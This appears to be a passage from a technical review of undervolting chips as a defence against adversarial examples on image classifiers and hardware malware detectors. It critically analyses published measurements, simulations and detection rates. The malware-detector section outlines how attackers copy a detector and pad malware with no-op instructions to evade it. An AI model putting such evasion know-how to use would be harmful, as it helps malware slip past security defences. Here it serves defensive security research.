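VPP does not mention such crashes, although its set-up was nearly the same. One of its figures shows the accuracy of three networks falling as the FPGA's voltage drops, and this is the only direct evidence in either paper of what real undervolting does to a network. The figure covers 850, 750, 650, 580, 565, 555 and 545 mV, but according to the text the board stops functioning below 637 mV, so four of the seven points lie in the crash region. These voltages would fit the ZCU102, where Salami and colleagues found that accuracy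 held down to 570 mV and the boards stopped responding at 540 mV. VPP doesn't explain the discrepancy or give fault rates that would help resolve it.

Salami and colleagues' experiment most clearly demonstrates that real undervolting can change a network's predictions. They ran five image classifiers on their three boards, with the weights rounded to 8-bit integers. As they lowered the voltage from 570 to 540 mV, accuracy fell, gradually at first, to the level of random guessing. Networks with more parameters lost accuracy sooner, as did networks rounded to fewer than 8 bits. They were studying how to save power, so they tested no attacks.

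### A graphics card whose errors barely matter

Omidi and colleagues (2026) repeated SecureVolt's experiment on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. They multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times at the nominal voltage and again at the lowest stable voltage, then compared the outputs bit by bit. In their training runs, the lowest stable voltage was 0.806 V for two networks and 0.837 V for a third, compared with a nominal 1.031 V, with the clock unchanged at 1,980 MHz.

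Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, mostly in its low-order bits, and far fewer were in the exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the number by roughly one part in ten million, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it by a factor of $2^{128}$. A trained network had nearly the same accuracy at both voltages.

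Undervolting this card therefore cannot protect a model during inference. If the errors are too small to change the network's predictions, they are also too small to undo an adversarial example or obscure the model's confidence on a member of the training set. Omidi and colleagues undervolt the card only during training.

The number format is probably one reason the card behaved so differently from Salami and colleagues' boards. An 8-bit integer has no mantissa to absorb an error, and flipping its top bit shifts the value by half the available range. Another reason may be that the card became unstable before its arithmetic errors grew large, in which case it has almost no critical region that this defence could use.

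It is also unclear whether low voltage caused the flips. Late signals should affect the high-order bits of a sum first, because carries take longest to reach them, and SecureVolt found no errors in the lowest bits. Graphics cards can also produce different low-order bits at nominal voltage if they add the same numbers in a different order. Omidi and colleagues don't report comparing two runs at nominal voltage, which would have shown how many flips occur anyway.

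| Device | Voltage at which errors appeared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-5557U processor (Islam and colleagues, SecureVolt) | 103 to 145 mV below the base voltage | Wrong products; no network run on the undervolted chip |
| ZCU104 board (Majumdar and colleagues) | 0.660 to 0.648 V | The control program crashed frequently |
| ZCU104 board (Islam and colleagues, VPP) | 0.702 to 0.637 V in the text, but the accuracy figure runs down to 0.545 V | Accuracy fell |
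| Three ZCU102 boards (Salami and colleagues) | 0.570 to 0.540 V | Accuracy fell until the networks guessed at random |
| RTX 3090 graphics card (Omidi and colleagues) | 0.806 or 0.837 V, the lowest stable settings in training | Tiny errors; accuracy almost unchanged |

### Does the same error come back?

Majumdar and colleagues describe undervolting errors as recurring at the same weak spots within a chip, with the spots varying randomly from chip to chip. They took this from earlier work on processors and did not measure it on their board. Part of their defence depends on it, because they briefly retrain the network on the undervolted chip to adapt it to that chip's errors, which works only if the errors stay in the same places.

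SecureVolt reports the opposite, since its errors came and went between runs of the same multiplication.

A defence can rely on a secret pattern of errors that is fixed for each device, or on errors that change from run to run, so that the model's behaviour varies even for an attacker who owns the device. Evidence for one kind of error does not support a defence that needs the other.

Both descriptions may be partly right. Manufacturing determines which paths on a chip are slowest, so the places where errors can occur stay fixed, but whether an error occurs there at a given moment also depends on the values being computed. Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues (2025), in *GAVINA*, simulated an accelerator of their own design, modelling the delay of every logic gate. They found that the chance of an error depends on the correct result, with higher rates near some powers of two, and on the circuit's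 previous result, which determines which signals have to change. The same multiplication can therefore be right or wrong depending on the one before it.

This second effect would make a poor moving-target defence. An accelerator usually processes a picture in a fixed order, so running the same picture again repeats the same sequence of operations and, after the first few, produces the same errors.

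Fornt and colleagues also describe a source of real randomness called metastability. If a signal is still changing when a storage cell captures it, the cell can hang between 0 and 1 before it settles. They estimate that a single unprotected cell in their 12-nanometre technology, clocked at 100 MHz, would fail in this way about once every microsecond. Small changes in temperature and supply voltage add more variation.

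An operator can check a chip by sending it the same picture a few hundred times and seeing whether the raw scores change. None of the FPGA studies reports this test. Salami and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and found negligible variation, but average accuracy can stay the same even if every error differs between runs.

### Stand-ins for an undervolted chip

Most of the evidence that undervolting protects models comes from software that imitates it. Majumdar and colleagues used such software because they could not keep their board running and their accelerator does not support training. VPP used it because the method needs a model's internal values, which the accelerator does not expose. Fornt and colleagues report that their gate-by-gate simulation took about two hours to classify one thumbnail, so a full test set would take years.

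Majumdar and colleagues flipped random bits in the accelerator's 256 multiply-and-add units while the board ran at a voltage where it worked correctly. For most experiments they used a software copy of the network, rounded to 8-bit integers, and injected errors after every convolution layer, where an image network does most of its computation. Their main results assume that each error flips half of the bits in the affected value. To validate the software, they plotted VGG-16's accuracy on unaltered pictures against the error rate for both the board and the software, and the curves agreed for three kinds of bit flip. They conclude that software can accurately replicate the effects of undervolting the FPGA. But the board's errors were injected too, so the comparison doesn't test whether the software reproduces the errors that undervolting causes.

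SecureVolt's simulated errors are closer to measured ones, because Islam and colleagues based their fault model on errors they had seen on the processor. They inject random errors into the results of multiplications at rates from one in a million to one in a thousand, but report no comparison with a network running on an undervolted chip. To link fault rates to voltages, they used a simulated 45-nanometre circuit, whose fault rate climbs gradually as the supply drops by 190 mV, from 0.95 to 0.76 V. On their real processor, the fault rate rose 10,000-fold over a drop of only 8 mV.

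VPP replaces undervolting with Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, which it adds to the output of a layer before the activation function $\Phi$:

$$\tilde{y} = \Phi(w^\top x + \alpha), \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The argument is that a bit flip at a random position in each arithmetic unit adds up to such noise across a layer. Islam and colleagues then compared accuracy curves from software with increasing noise $\sigma$ to those from the FPGA with decreasing voltage, and found that they matched very well.

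This match is weaker evidence than it seems. In both cases accuracy falls from the same starting point towards guessing, and nothing fixes in advance which $\sigma$ belongs to which voltage, so the curves can be made to coincide by stretching one axis. The evidence is a little stronger because the same alignment worked for three different networks, but the voltages in question are the ones that contradict the text. Accuracy on unaltered inputs also cannot show whether the errors average to zero, are independent of the input or change between runs, and these properties decide how hard the model is to attack. For instance, an attacker who averages many outputs gets a good estimate of the exact model's scores if the noise has a mean of zero, but not if the errors are fixed.

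More detailed studies suggest that real errors are more complex. In Fornt and colleagues' simulation, high-order bits failed much more often than low-order ones, and an error in one bit made errors in its neighbours more likely. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million simulator hours to inject faults into the logic gates of a graphics processor. Most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number", and the paper concludes that the errors are structured and not independent. The injected faults represent hardware defects in general, so the proportions may differ under low voltage. SecureVolt's examples, which have five or six wrong bits in clusters, also suggest that errors are structured.

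Fornt and colleagues built a better software model of the errors. They used the detailed simulation to fill a table with the probability that each bit flips, given the correct value, the previous value and errors in the higher-order bits. They then checked the model against the detailed simulation on 30 pictures. It still models a simulated chip, not a physical one, but it keeps the structure that bit flips at random positions and Gaussian noise leave out. Their design also avoids the crash that stopped Majumdar and colleagues, because only the arithmetic array runs at the reduced voltage, while control logic and memories have separate supplies.

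### Temperature and differences between chips

Salami and colleagues varied the temperature of their boards between 34 and 52 °C by adjusting the fan. At the same reduced voltage, the hotter boards classified pictures more accurately because they made fewer computing errors. In modern chips at low voltage, heat makes circuits faster. Intel's *Software-based Thermal Glitching* describes an opposite effect, in which heat raises the resistance of metal and slows signals. Which effect is stronger depends on the chip and its voltage.

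On a board like Salami and colleagues', where heat reduces errors, an operator who sets the voltage on a cold day will get fewer errors, and presumably less protection, when the device warms up, whereas on a chip that slows down with heat, the operator will get more errors and perhaps a crash. Intel's article discusses attacks that heat a processor through software, so the operator may not fully control the temperature. In SecureVolt, Islam and colleagues recommend adjusting the voltage as the temperature changes.

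Temperature affects the required voltage enough to be a problem for any fixed setting. Juffinger and colleagues estimate that manufacturers reserve about 3.5% of the supply voltage as a margin for temperature, which is 35 mV on a 1 V supply. That is more than four times the 8 mV drop that raised the error rate on SecureVolt's processor from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

An operator also cannot copy the voltage setting from one device to another. Salami and colleagues found a 31 mV spread among their three boards, as wide as the average critical region they measured, so a voltage that gives usable errors on one board may give none on another, or crash it. Juffinger and colleagues note large differences even between cores of the same processor. They also put the margin for ageing at about 12% of the supply voltage, since transistors can become about 15% slower over ten years at more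 than 100 °C. A voltage chosen for a new chip will therefore produce more errors as the chip ages, unless the operator recalibrates it.

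## Setting the error rate for classifiers and malware detectors

An operator who can control a chip's error rate must choose one high enough to disrupt attacks but low enough to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. Whether such a rate exists depends mostly on how the margins of clean inputs compare with those of adversarial examples.

### How noise can undo an attack

Suppose the errors add noise to the margin $m$, and the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero with spread (standard deviation) $s$. The prediction flips if the noise is negative and larger in size than the margin, which happens with probability

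$$P_{flip} = \Phi(-m/s)$$

In this calculation, $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, not the activation function usually written with the same symbol. The margin is a gap between raw scores, before softmax, so it can exceed 1.

At $s = 1$, a clean picture with a margin of 5 flips about three times in ten million runs. An adversarial example that has just crossed the decision boundary, with the wrong class leading by 0.2, flips 42% of the time, usually back to the right class because that is the runner-up. But if the attacker pushes the example until the wrong class leads by 5, the noise almost never flips it back. The table gives the chance of a flip for these inputs, and for a clean picture with a thin margin, at four noise levels.

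| Spread $s$ | Clean picture, margin 5 | Clean picture, margin 1 | Adversarial example, margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 46% | 49% |

Raising $s$ from 0.1 to 1 helps the defender a great deal. Raising it from 1 to 3 undoes only another 5% of the adversarial examples and lowers accuracy on the clean pictures with thin margins by 21 points.

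Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the spread for a real network. If Gaussian noise with variance $\nu$ enters at a hidden layer $h$, the spread of the margin is approximately

$$s \approx \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \nabla_h m \rVert_2$$

where the gradient measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in that layer. The same noise therefore has more effect on some inputs than on others. This gives the defender a way to set the noise before running any attack: divide each test picture's margin by its gradient and sort the results. The noise that costs 1% of clean accuracy is proportional to the value below which 1% of these ratios fall. The ratios were higher in the deeper layers, so noise there gave more protection for the same loss of accuracy.

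How much this protects a model depends on the network. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the noise to lower clean accuracy on ImageNet by one or two percentage points, then ran Square, an attack that uses the model's scores, for 10,000 queries. Accuracy under attack was 22.2% on VGG19 and 69.1% on DeiT, a newer type of network, compared with 0% on both without noise.

In the simple calculation, no adversarial example flips more than half the time, but some experiments did much better. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020), PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks cut accuracy to 0%. Slightly disturbing the attacked images before classifying them restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with clean accuracy of 93.56% and 76.13%.

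Curvature is a likely reason. If noise $\epsilon$ moves the input, a class's score changes by approximately

$$f(x+\epsilon) - f(x) \approx \epsilon^T \nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^T \nabla^2 f(x)\,\epsilon$$

The first term averages to zero over many draws of the noise, but the second, which depends on curvature, may not. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that curvature was about ten times larger around adversarial examples than around the original images. An adversarial example may sit in a small pocket of the wrong class, so noise in almost any direction would move it out of that pocket.

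Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that the noise leaves the average output unchanged, and they count an attack as successful if it fools the model in most runs. Under these assumptions, every adversarial example for the exact model also fools the noisy one, so the noise helps only by disrupting the attacker's search. An attacker who compares noisy scores before and after a small step will sometimes keep a bad step or reject a good one. At worst, the noise makes this choice no better than a coin toss, and the attacker can reduce its influence by taking larger steps.

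### Why many attacks stop near the boundary

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines a minimum-norm attack as a search for the smallest change that causes any misclassification. If an adversarial example lies well inside the wrong class, the attacker can shrink the change a little and still get the wrong label, so the search ends at the boundary, where the margin is close to zero.

HopSkipJump returns to the decision boundary at every step because its gradient estimate is valid only near the boundary, as Chen and colleagues explain. The Carlini-Wagner attack also stops at the boundary if its required margin $\kappa$ is zero.

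PGD normally keeps raising the loss until it reaches the limit on how much it may change the picture, so its examples tend to end up far inside the wrong class, where noise should not restore the right label. Dziedzic and Krishnan could recover labels from PGD examples because they had tuned the attack to minimise the change. They call the range in which noise restores the right label a "recovery window". They found that an attacker can close it with larger but still imperceptible changes, without knowing what kind of noise the defender uses.

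The size of the disturbance also mattered much more than its type. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, image compression and colour reduction all gave similar recovery curves. If the same holds for hardware errors, an operator needs to control their overall size more than their exact distribution.

### SecureVolt's search for the best rate

Islam and colleagues looked for the best fault rate in SecureVolt, which extends their 2021 conference paper, *Lower Voltage for Higher Security*. They tested LeNet-5 on MNIST, AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet. They trained each network normally, then simulated faults in its convolution layers at rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, without retraining.

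They attacked each faulty model with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, each in an $L_2$ and an $L_\infty$ version. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the accuracy because the faults are random. Repeating the experiments 150 times changed the averages by less than 1%.

The AlexNet results show most clearly how to choose an operating point. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. In the three middle attack columns, the attacker attacked the faulty model directly. In the last column, the attacker made the examples on the exact model and then tried them on the faulty one.

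| Fault rate | Clean | Carlini-Wagner ($L_2$) | HopSkipJump ($L_2$) | HopSkipJump ($L_\infty$) | Carlini-Wagner ($L_2$), made on exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 87.5 | 10.05 | 5.51 | 4.82 | 10.05 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 86.04 | 14.72 | 34.37 | 39.38 | 35.20 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 84.83 | 81.09 | 79.58 | 77.69 | 77.08 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 75.62 | 24.76 | 39.21 | 43.19 | 64.33 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 19.26 | 20.91 | 13.38 | 10.03 | 29.17 |

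An error rate of $10^{-5}$ is the obvious choice. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.67 points and keeps robust accuracy within about 8 points of clean accuracy in every column. The range of good rates is narrow. At $10^{-6}$ the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds almost as often as on the exact model. Those two rates were only 3 mV apart on the group's own processor, so setting the voltage 3 mV too high would reduce accuracy under that attack from 81% to 15%.

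Dziedzic and Krishnan had an even narrower range of noise levels to work with when they added noise to the weights of a VGG-16 trained without it. Noise with a spread of 0.01 barely reduced clean accuracy but gave no robustness, and noise with a spread of 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing. They could use stronger noise only after training the network with it. Noise in the intermediate results worked better than noise in the weights. This gives SecureVolt some support, because a faulty multiplication disturbs the intermediate results.

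The drop at $10^{-4}$ is harder to explain. More noise should still undo adversarial examples near the boundary, and robust accuracy should fall roughly in line with clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by 9 points, but accuracy under Carlini-Wagner fell by 56. When the attacker used the exact model, it fell by only 13, which fits the margin account much better. Islam and colleagues do not explain the difference.

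Tests by Nguyen and colleagues independently support the HopSkipJump results. They ran SignFlip, another label-only attack, on CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian noise in their hidden layers. The noise raised accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 82.5% on ResNet-50 and from 6.4% to 76.5% on VGG19, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 and 2.8 points respectively. However, RayS, a third label-only attack, was more effective than the score-based attacks, even against the noisy networks.

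SecureVolt's results for PGD do not fit the margin account. PGD pushes examples well past the boundary, yet AlexNet's accuracy under the $L_\infty$ version was about 83% at a fault rate of $10^{-5}$. It is therefore doubtful that the attack worked properly.

### The best rate differs between networks and attacks

A rate of $10^{-5}$ was not the best choice for every network. The table compares it with $10^{-4}$ for all five.

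| Network | Clean accuracy: exact / $10^{-5}$ / $10^{-4}$ | Carlini-Wagner ($L_2$): $10^{-5}$ / $10^{-4}$ | HopSkipJump ($L_\infty$): $10^{-5}$ / $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98.7 / 96.05 / 85.26 | 41.98 / 82.51 | 25.19 / 79.63 |
| AlexNet | 87.5 / 84.83 / 75.62 | 81.09 / 24.76 | 77.69 / 43.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 71 / 69.77 / 68.12 | 66.04 / 11.28 | 23.59 / 65.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.66 / 77.73 / 71.82 | 73.59 / 50.64 | 73.18 / 61.95 |
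| VGG-16 | 71.5 / 70.14 / 54.2 | 68.29 / 37.46 | 68.05 / 50.49 |

An error rate of $10^{-5}$ is clearly better for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. No tested rate works well for ResNet-18. HopSkipJump cuts its accuracy to 24% at $10^{-5}$, and Carlini-Wagner cuts it to 11% at $10^{-4}$. An operator must choose one rate, while an attacker can try both attacks and use whichever works.

SecureVolt reports a loss of 1.4 to 2.9 points of clean accuracy, but its figures for LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 are for error rates at which the defence is weak against at least one attack. LeNet-5 loses 2.65 points at an error rate of $10^{-5}$, where it does badly against both attacks in the table. At $10^{-4}$, where it resists them, it loses 13.4 points. ResNet-18 loses 2.88 points at $10^{-4}$, where Carlini-Wagner succeeds.

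Islam and colleagues say LeNet-5 needs a higher error rate because it is shallow. They inject faults after every convolution layer, and LeNet-5 has only three. The number of multiplications probably matters too, so a rate that suits one network may have no effect on another, even on the same chip. LeNet-5's convolution layers perform roughly 400,000 multiplications per picture, so at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per multiplication, about two-thirds of runs contain no error and match the exact model. ResNet-50 performs about four billion, so the same rate gives about 4,000 errors per picture.

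Islam and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 to test how well adversarial examples made on the exact model transferred. With no faults, and at three of the four fault rates, accuracy under HopSkipJump is exactly 8.87 points lower than under Carlini-Wagner, and accuracy under PGD is exactly 0.06 points higher than under Carlini-Wagner. Independent measurements should not produce such constant differences, and the paper does not comment on them. Until someone repeats the experiment, the CIFAR-10 figures are the better evidence.

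### Measuring how much the answers vary

The operator can also measure the noise without running an attack. Islam and colleagues classified each test picture 100 times on the faulty model and calculated how much the probabilities varied:

$$MU(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_i\right)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $N = 100$ is the number of runs, $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $i$ in run $j$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all runs. For AlexNet at a fault rate of $10^{-5}$, the result was 0.0068. Uncertainty rose and accuracy fell as the fault rate increased, so Islam and colleagues see the low value as a sign that $10^{-5}$ is a good choice.

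The figure of 0.0068 looks small because the formula averages over all ten classes. If the variation is mostly between two competing classes, each one's probability typically moves by about 0.18 from run to run, which is enough to change the label of a picture whose top two classes are close. The measure's maximum also falls as the number of classes grows, from 0.09 for ten classes to about 0.001 for a thousand. An operator can therefore use it to compare voltages for one model, but not to compare AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

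### Undervolting a malware detector

Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh also proposed undervolting for hardware malware detectors, which judge whether a program is malicious from how it behaves on the processor, in *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021; revised version published at the DAC design conference in 2023). Many such detectors read the processor's performance counters, but these can give different values for the same program. The researchers instead used Intel's Pin tool to count how often a program executes each category of instruction.

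The detector is a small neural network with 50 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The data consisted of 3,000 malicious programs, including trojans, worms and password stealers, and 600 harmless ones. Without hardware errors, the detector classified 92.7% of the programs correctly, catching 92.6% of the malware and wrongly flagging 7% of the harmless programs.

The attacker has only black-box access to the detector and cannot alter a program as freely as a picture, because the malware still has to work. The attacker first runs programs through the detector and trains a copy on its verdicts. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to find which kinds of instruction make a program look harmless, and inserts them throughout the malware in a form that has no effect, such as adding zero to a register. The copy of the exact detector agreed with the original on more than 99% of programs.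 Inserting one instruction into each basic block (a stretch of code without branches) reduced detection from about 92% to about 24%.

To simulate the undervolted detector, Islam and colleagues injected errors into its arithmetic at a rate of one in ten operations. They tried three types of copy, each with both the detector's own training data and separate data.

| Attacker's copy | Data for the copy | Copy agrees with detector: exact → faulty | Evasive malware that gets through: exact → faulty |
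|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Detector's own | 99% → 86% | 84% → 5.85% |
| Neural network | Separate | 99% → 75.5% | 81.2% → 4.17% |
| Logistic regression | Detector's own | 92% → 76% | 72% → 9.7% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92% → 71% | 70.5% → 4.32% |
| Decision tree | Detector's own | 92% → 70% | 33% → 6.15% |
| Decision tree | Separate | 92% → 68% | 31.25% → 5.81% |

The paper's main claim is that the faulty detector catches more than 94% of evasive malware while losing less than 2% in accuracy. The detection figure holds for four of the six copies. The lowest rate, 90.3%, was for a logistic regression copy trained on the detector's own data.

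The exact detector misses 7.4% of ordinary malware, but five of the six copies produced evasive malware that slipped through less often than that. Malware altered to avoid detection should not be easier to catch. A possible explanation is that the researchers altered only programs that the detector had caught before, but they do not say so.

The fall in agreement also overstates how badly the copying failed. The detector can give different answers on different runs, so no copy can agree with it every time. A theorem in the 2021 version shows that the best possible copy disagrees with the detector at most twice as often as the detector's worst run is wrong. At 0.1 the detector is wrong about 9% of the time. If no run is much worse than that, a good enough copy should agree with it on at least 81% of programs. Four of the six copies were based on simpler models than the detector, and all were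 trained on limited data, so an attacker with more queries could probably do better. Islam and colleagues conclude that copying remains possible as long as the errors hardly affect accuracy.

RHMD, an earlier defence, switches at random between several detectors. The undervolted detector caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that the strongest version of RHMD missed, with accuracy less than 2% lower.

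### Choosing the detector's error rate

Accuracy falls by about 2 points at an error rate of 0.1 and by roughly another 10 points at 0.4. Of the attack's two steps, copying becomes harder as errors increase, but evasion becomes easier, because a detector that makes many mistakes also misses more evasive malware. Islam and colleagues consider rates above 0.2 impractical.

A detector may gain more from randomness than an image classifier because it checks a running program repeatedly. Suppose a piece of malware evades the detector by a margin of twice the noise spread. A single check catches it 2.3% of the time, while 100 independent checks catch it 90% of the time. But if one alarm is enough to stop a program, a harmless program with the same margin would also be stopped 90% of the time. In the 2021 version, the exact detector caught 85.7% of malware within 500 checks, compared with 84.4%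 at an error rate of 0.1 and 76.2% at 0.5, so the repeated checks did not make up for the errors.

The defence must also be protected, because malware that can raise the voltage can switch it off. Islam and colleagues suggest running the detector either on a separate co-processor with its own voltage regulator or inside a protected area of the main processor that has exclusive control of the voltage. In the second design, the processor lowers the voltage only after entering the protected area and restores it before leaving, to avoid causing errors in other programs.

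It is unclear whether a real chip could produce enough errors. The highest rate in the group's voltage measurements was one error in 100,000 multiplications, 10,000 times below the rate they simulated. The detector performs only about 2,550 multiplications per decision, so at the measured rate roughly one decision in 40 would contain an error and the rest would match the undefended detector's. A lower voltage would produce more errors but could also crash the machine. The measurements are also uncertain, because the 2021 version gives the same voltages and error rates for a clock speed of 3.1 GHz that SecureVolt gives for 2.2 GHz, although errors should start at a higher voltage when the clock is faster. Islam and colleagues write that they could not tell whether the errors on the real processor occurred in its memory or its arithmetic. They therefore used the undervolted processor only to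 measure memory use, speed and power, and took all their detection results from the simulation.

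## Detecting altered inputs by comparing two runs

A device that can run a network both with and without errors can compare the two answers and reject any input on which they differ. Majumdar and colleagues built two versions of their undervolting defence, one that compares two runs and a simpler one that runs each input only once.

### One run or two

In the single-run version, the chip works at a reduced voltage with a known error rate, and the device accepts the faulty model's prediction. An adversarial example fails if the errors happen to move it back into its original class. Majumdar and colleagues call this correction. It takes no extra time, but it worked on only about half of the adversarial examples they tried.

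In the two-run version, called detection, the chip classifies the input at nominal voltage and then again at the reduced voltage. If the two classes match, the chip accepts the input. Otherwise it flags it as adversarial. The second run doubles the time per input.

Detection is easier than correction because the errors only have to move the example out of the wrong class. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network classifies it as "yield". If the faulty run answers "speed limit", the disagreement reveals the attack even though neither answer is right. Detection also does less harm on clean inputs, because the device can return the exact model's answer for everything it accepts. The errors can then cause a false alarm but cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

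Software detectors used a similar idea earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. One of them ran each input many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and flagged the input if the outputs varied too much. It caught 95% of adversarial examples from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and 75% on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, but an attack designed for it still succeeded.

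### Adapting the network to the chip's errors

Undervolting alone raised far too many false alarms. At a 2% error rate, the highest Majumdar and colleagues simulated, the device accepted almost none of the clean ImageNet pictures. They therefore briefly retrained the network on each device, using a random sample of less than 0.6% of the training set, which is at most 300 pictures for CIFAR-10 and about 7,700 for ImageNet.

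They also soften the labels. An ordinary label gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0. A softened label is the list of probabilities that the original network gives for the picture, computed from its raw scores $z_i$ with a temperature $T$ above 1:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With scores of 5, 2 and 0, the usual $T = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, while $T = 5$ gives 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The softened label shows more clearly which wrong classes the network rates as most similar to the right one. Defensive distillation, which the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated, softens its labels in the same way.

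During retraining, the chip runs the forward pass on each picture at the reduced voltage, so the network learns to work with that chip's errors, provided they recur in the same places. The chip then returns to nominal voltage to calculate the weight updates, because errors at that stage would corrupt the weights.

After retraining, the device accepted 80% of clean ImageNet pictures at the 2% error rate. The softened labels mainly improved detection, raising the average detection rate from 76.2% with ordinary labels to 90.1% on ImageNet, and from 56.2% to 77.34% on CIFAR-10.

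On ImageNet, undervolting alone corrected an average of 18% of the adversarial examples, and undervolting with retraining corrected 52%. Some of the improvement may come from the new weights rather than the errors, because an adversarial example made for one set of weights often fails on another. Every design in the comparison included errors, so the results do not show what retraining would achieve without them. The device also has to store both sets of weights, because the reference run uses the original network.

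### What the detector caught

Majumdar and colleagues tested VGG-16 with ImageNet images and DenseNet with CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they used 1,000 clean images and 100 adversarial examples per attack. They simulated the errors as bit flips.

The attacks included three versions of Carlini-Wagner and a related attack, EAD, which also limits the sum of all the changes. These four aimed for a chosen class, either the network's least likely class or its next most likely one. DeepFool and the single-step FGSM attack aimed for any wrong class. The table gives the ImageNet results at a setting where the device accepted 89.9% of clean pictures.

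| Attack | Class the attacker aims for | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (three versions) and EAD | Least likely | 100% | 49–65% |
| Carlini-Wagner (three versions) and EAD | Next most likely | 92–96% | 51–66% |
| DeepFool | Any wrong class | 76% | 38% |
| FGSM | Any wrong class | 70% | 10% |

Detection worked best when the attacker targeted a class unlike the correct one. The weak result for DeepFool is surprising, because noise should easily undo its minimal changes. Majumdar and colleagues focus on newer attacks, arguing that adversarial training and other defences can handle the older ones. But an attacker can still use an older attack if it works, so a detector that misses 30% of FGSM examples would need one of those defences alongside it.

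With only 100 examples per attack, the figures are imprecise. A measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 79%, and even 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of 97%.

The headline averages of 90% and 77% combine results from different settings. On ImageNet, detection averaged 81% at an error rate of 0.02% and 97% at 2%, but at 2% the device also wrongly flagged a fifth of clean pictures. Majumdar and colleagues write that at some lower error rates the device detects more than 95% of adversarial examples and accepts more than 90% of clean pictures, but their detailed results are less favourable. When the device accepted 92.9% of clean ImageNet pictures, it caught 85.2% of adversarial examples, and on CIFAR-10 it accepted 93.5% and caught 81.25%.

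These acceptance figures do not measure clean accuracy. VGG-16 classifies only about 71.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so the device must also accept many pictures that both runs misclassify.

The simulation's error rates also apply to the finished outputs of each convolution layer, not to individual multiplications. In VGG-16's deeper layers, each output is the sum of 4,608 products. If one wrong product were enough to corrupt an output, an output error rate of 2% would need only one wrong multiplication in about 230,000, which is within the range that SecureVolt measured on a real processor. But the simulation flips half the bits of each affected output, and a single wrong product would probably do less damage.

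The type of error mattered little. Majumdar and colleagues tried flipping one bit, a quarter of the bits and half of the bits, setting the error rate each time so that the detector accepted the same proportion of clean pictures, and detection differed by at most 4%. Dziedzic and Krishnan found something similar for noise in general, which suggests that a detector does not need errors from undervolting.

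Feature Squeezing, a software method, runs the network on the original picture and on simplified copies, and flags the picture if the outputs differ too much. A variant with a single copy, smoothed by a small median filter, detected 79.4% of adversarial examples on ImageNet and 85.4% on CIFAR-10, while accepting almost the same share of clean pictures as undervolting. Undervolting detected about 6 percentage points more on ImageNet and about 4 fewer on CIFAR-10. Using both methods together raised detection to 91.6% on ImageNet and 89.5% on CIFAR-10, with slightly more false alarms.

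### How many of the alarms are real

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one input in a thousand is adversarial, and that the detector catches 90% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 10% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are adversarial and 999,000 are clean. The detector raises 900 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

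$$\frac{900}{900 + 99{,}900} \approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99 in 100 alarms are false because clean inputs far outnumber adversarial ones. Catching every adversarial example would raise the share of real alarms to only 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. If it were 1%, 8% of alarms would be real, and if it were 0.1%, 47% would be.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, among ten common pitfalls in security research. It recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, and discussing false alarms in relation to how common attacks are. Carlini and Wagner advise reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Majumdar and colleagues report no results for false-alarm rates below about 6%.

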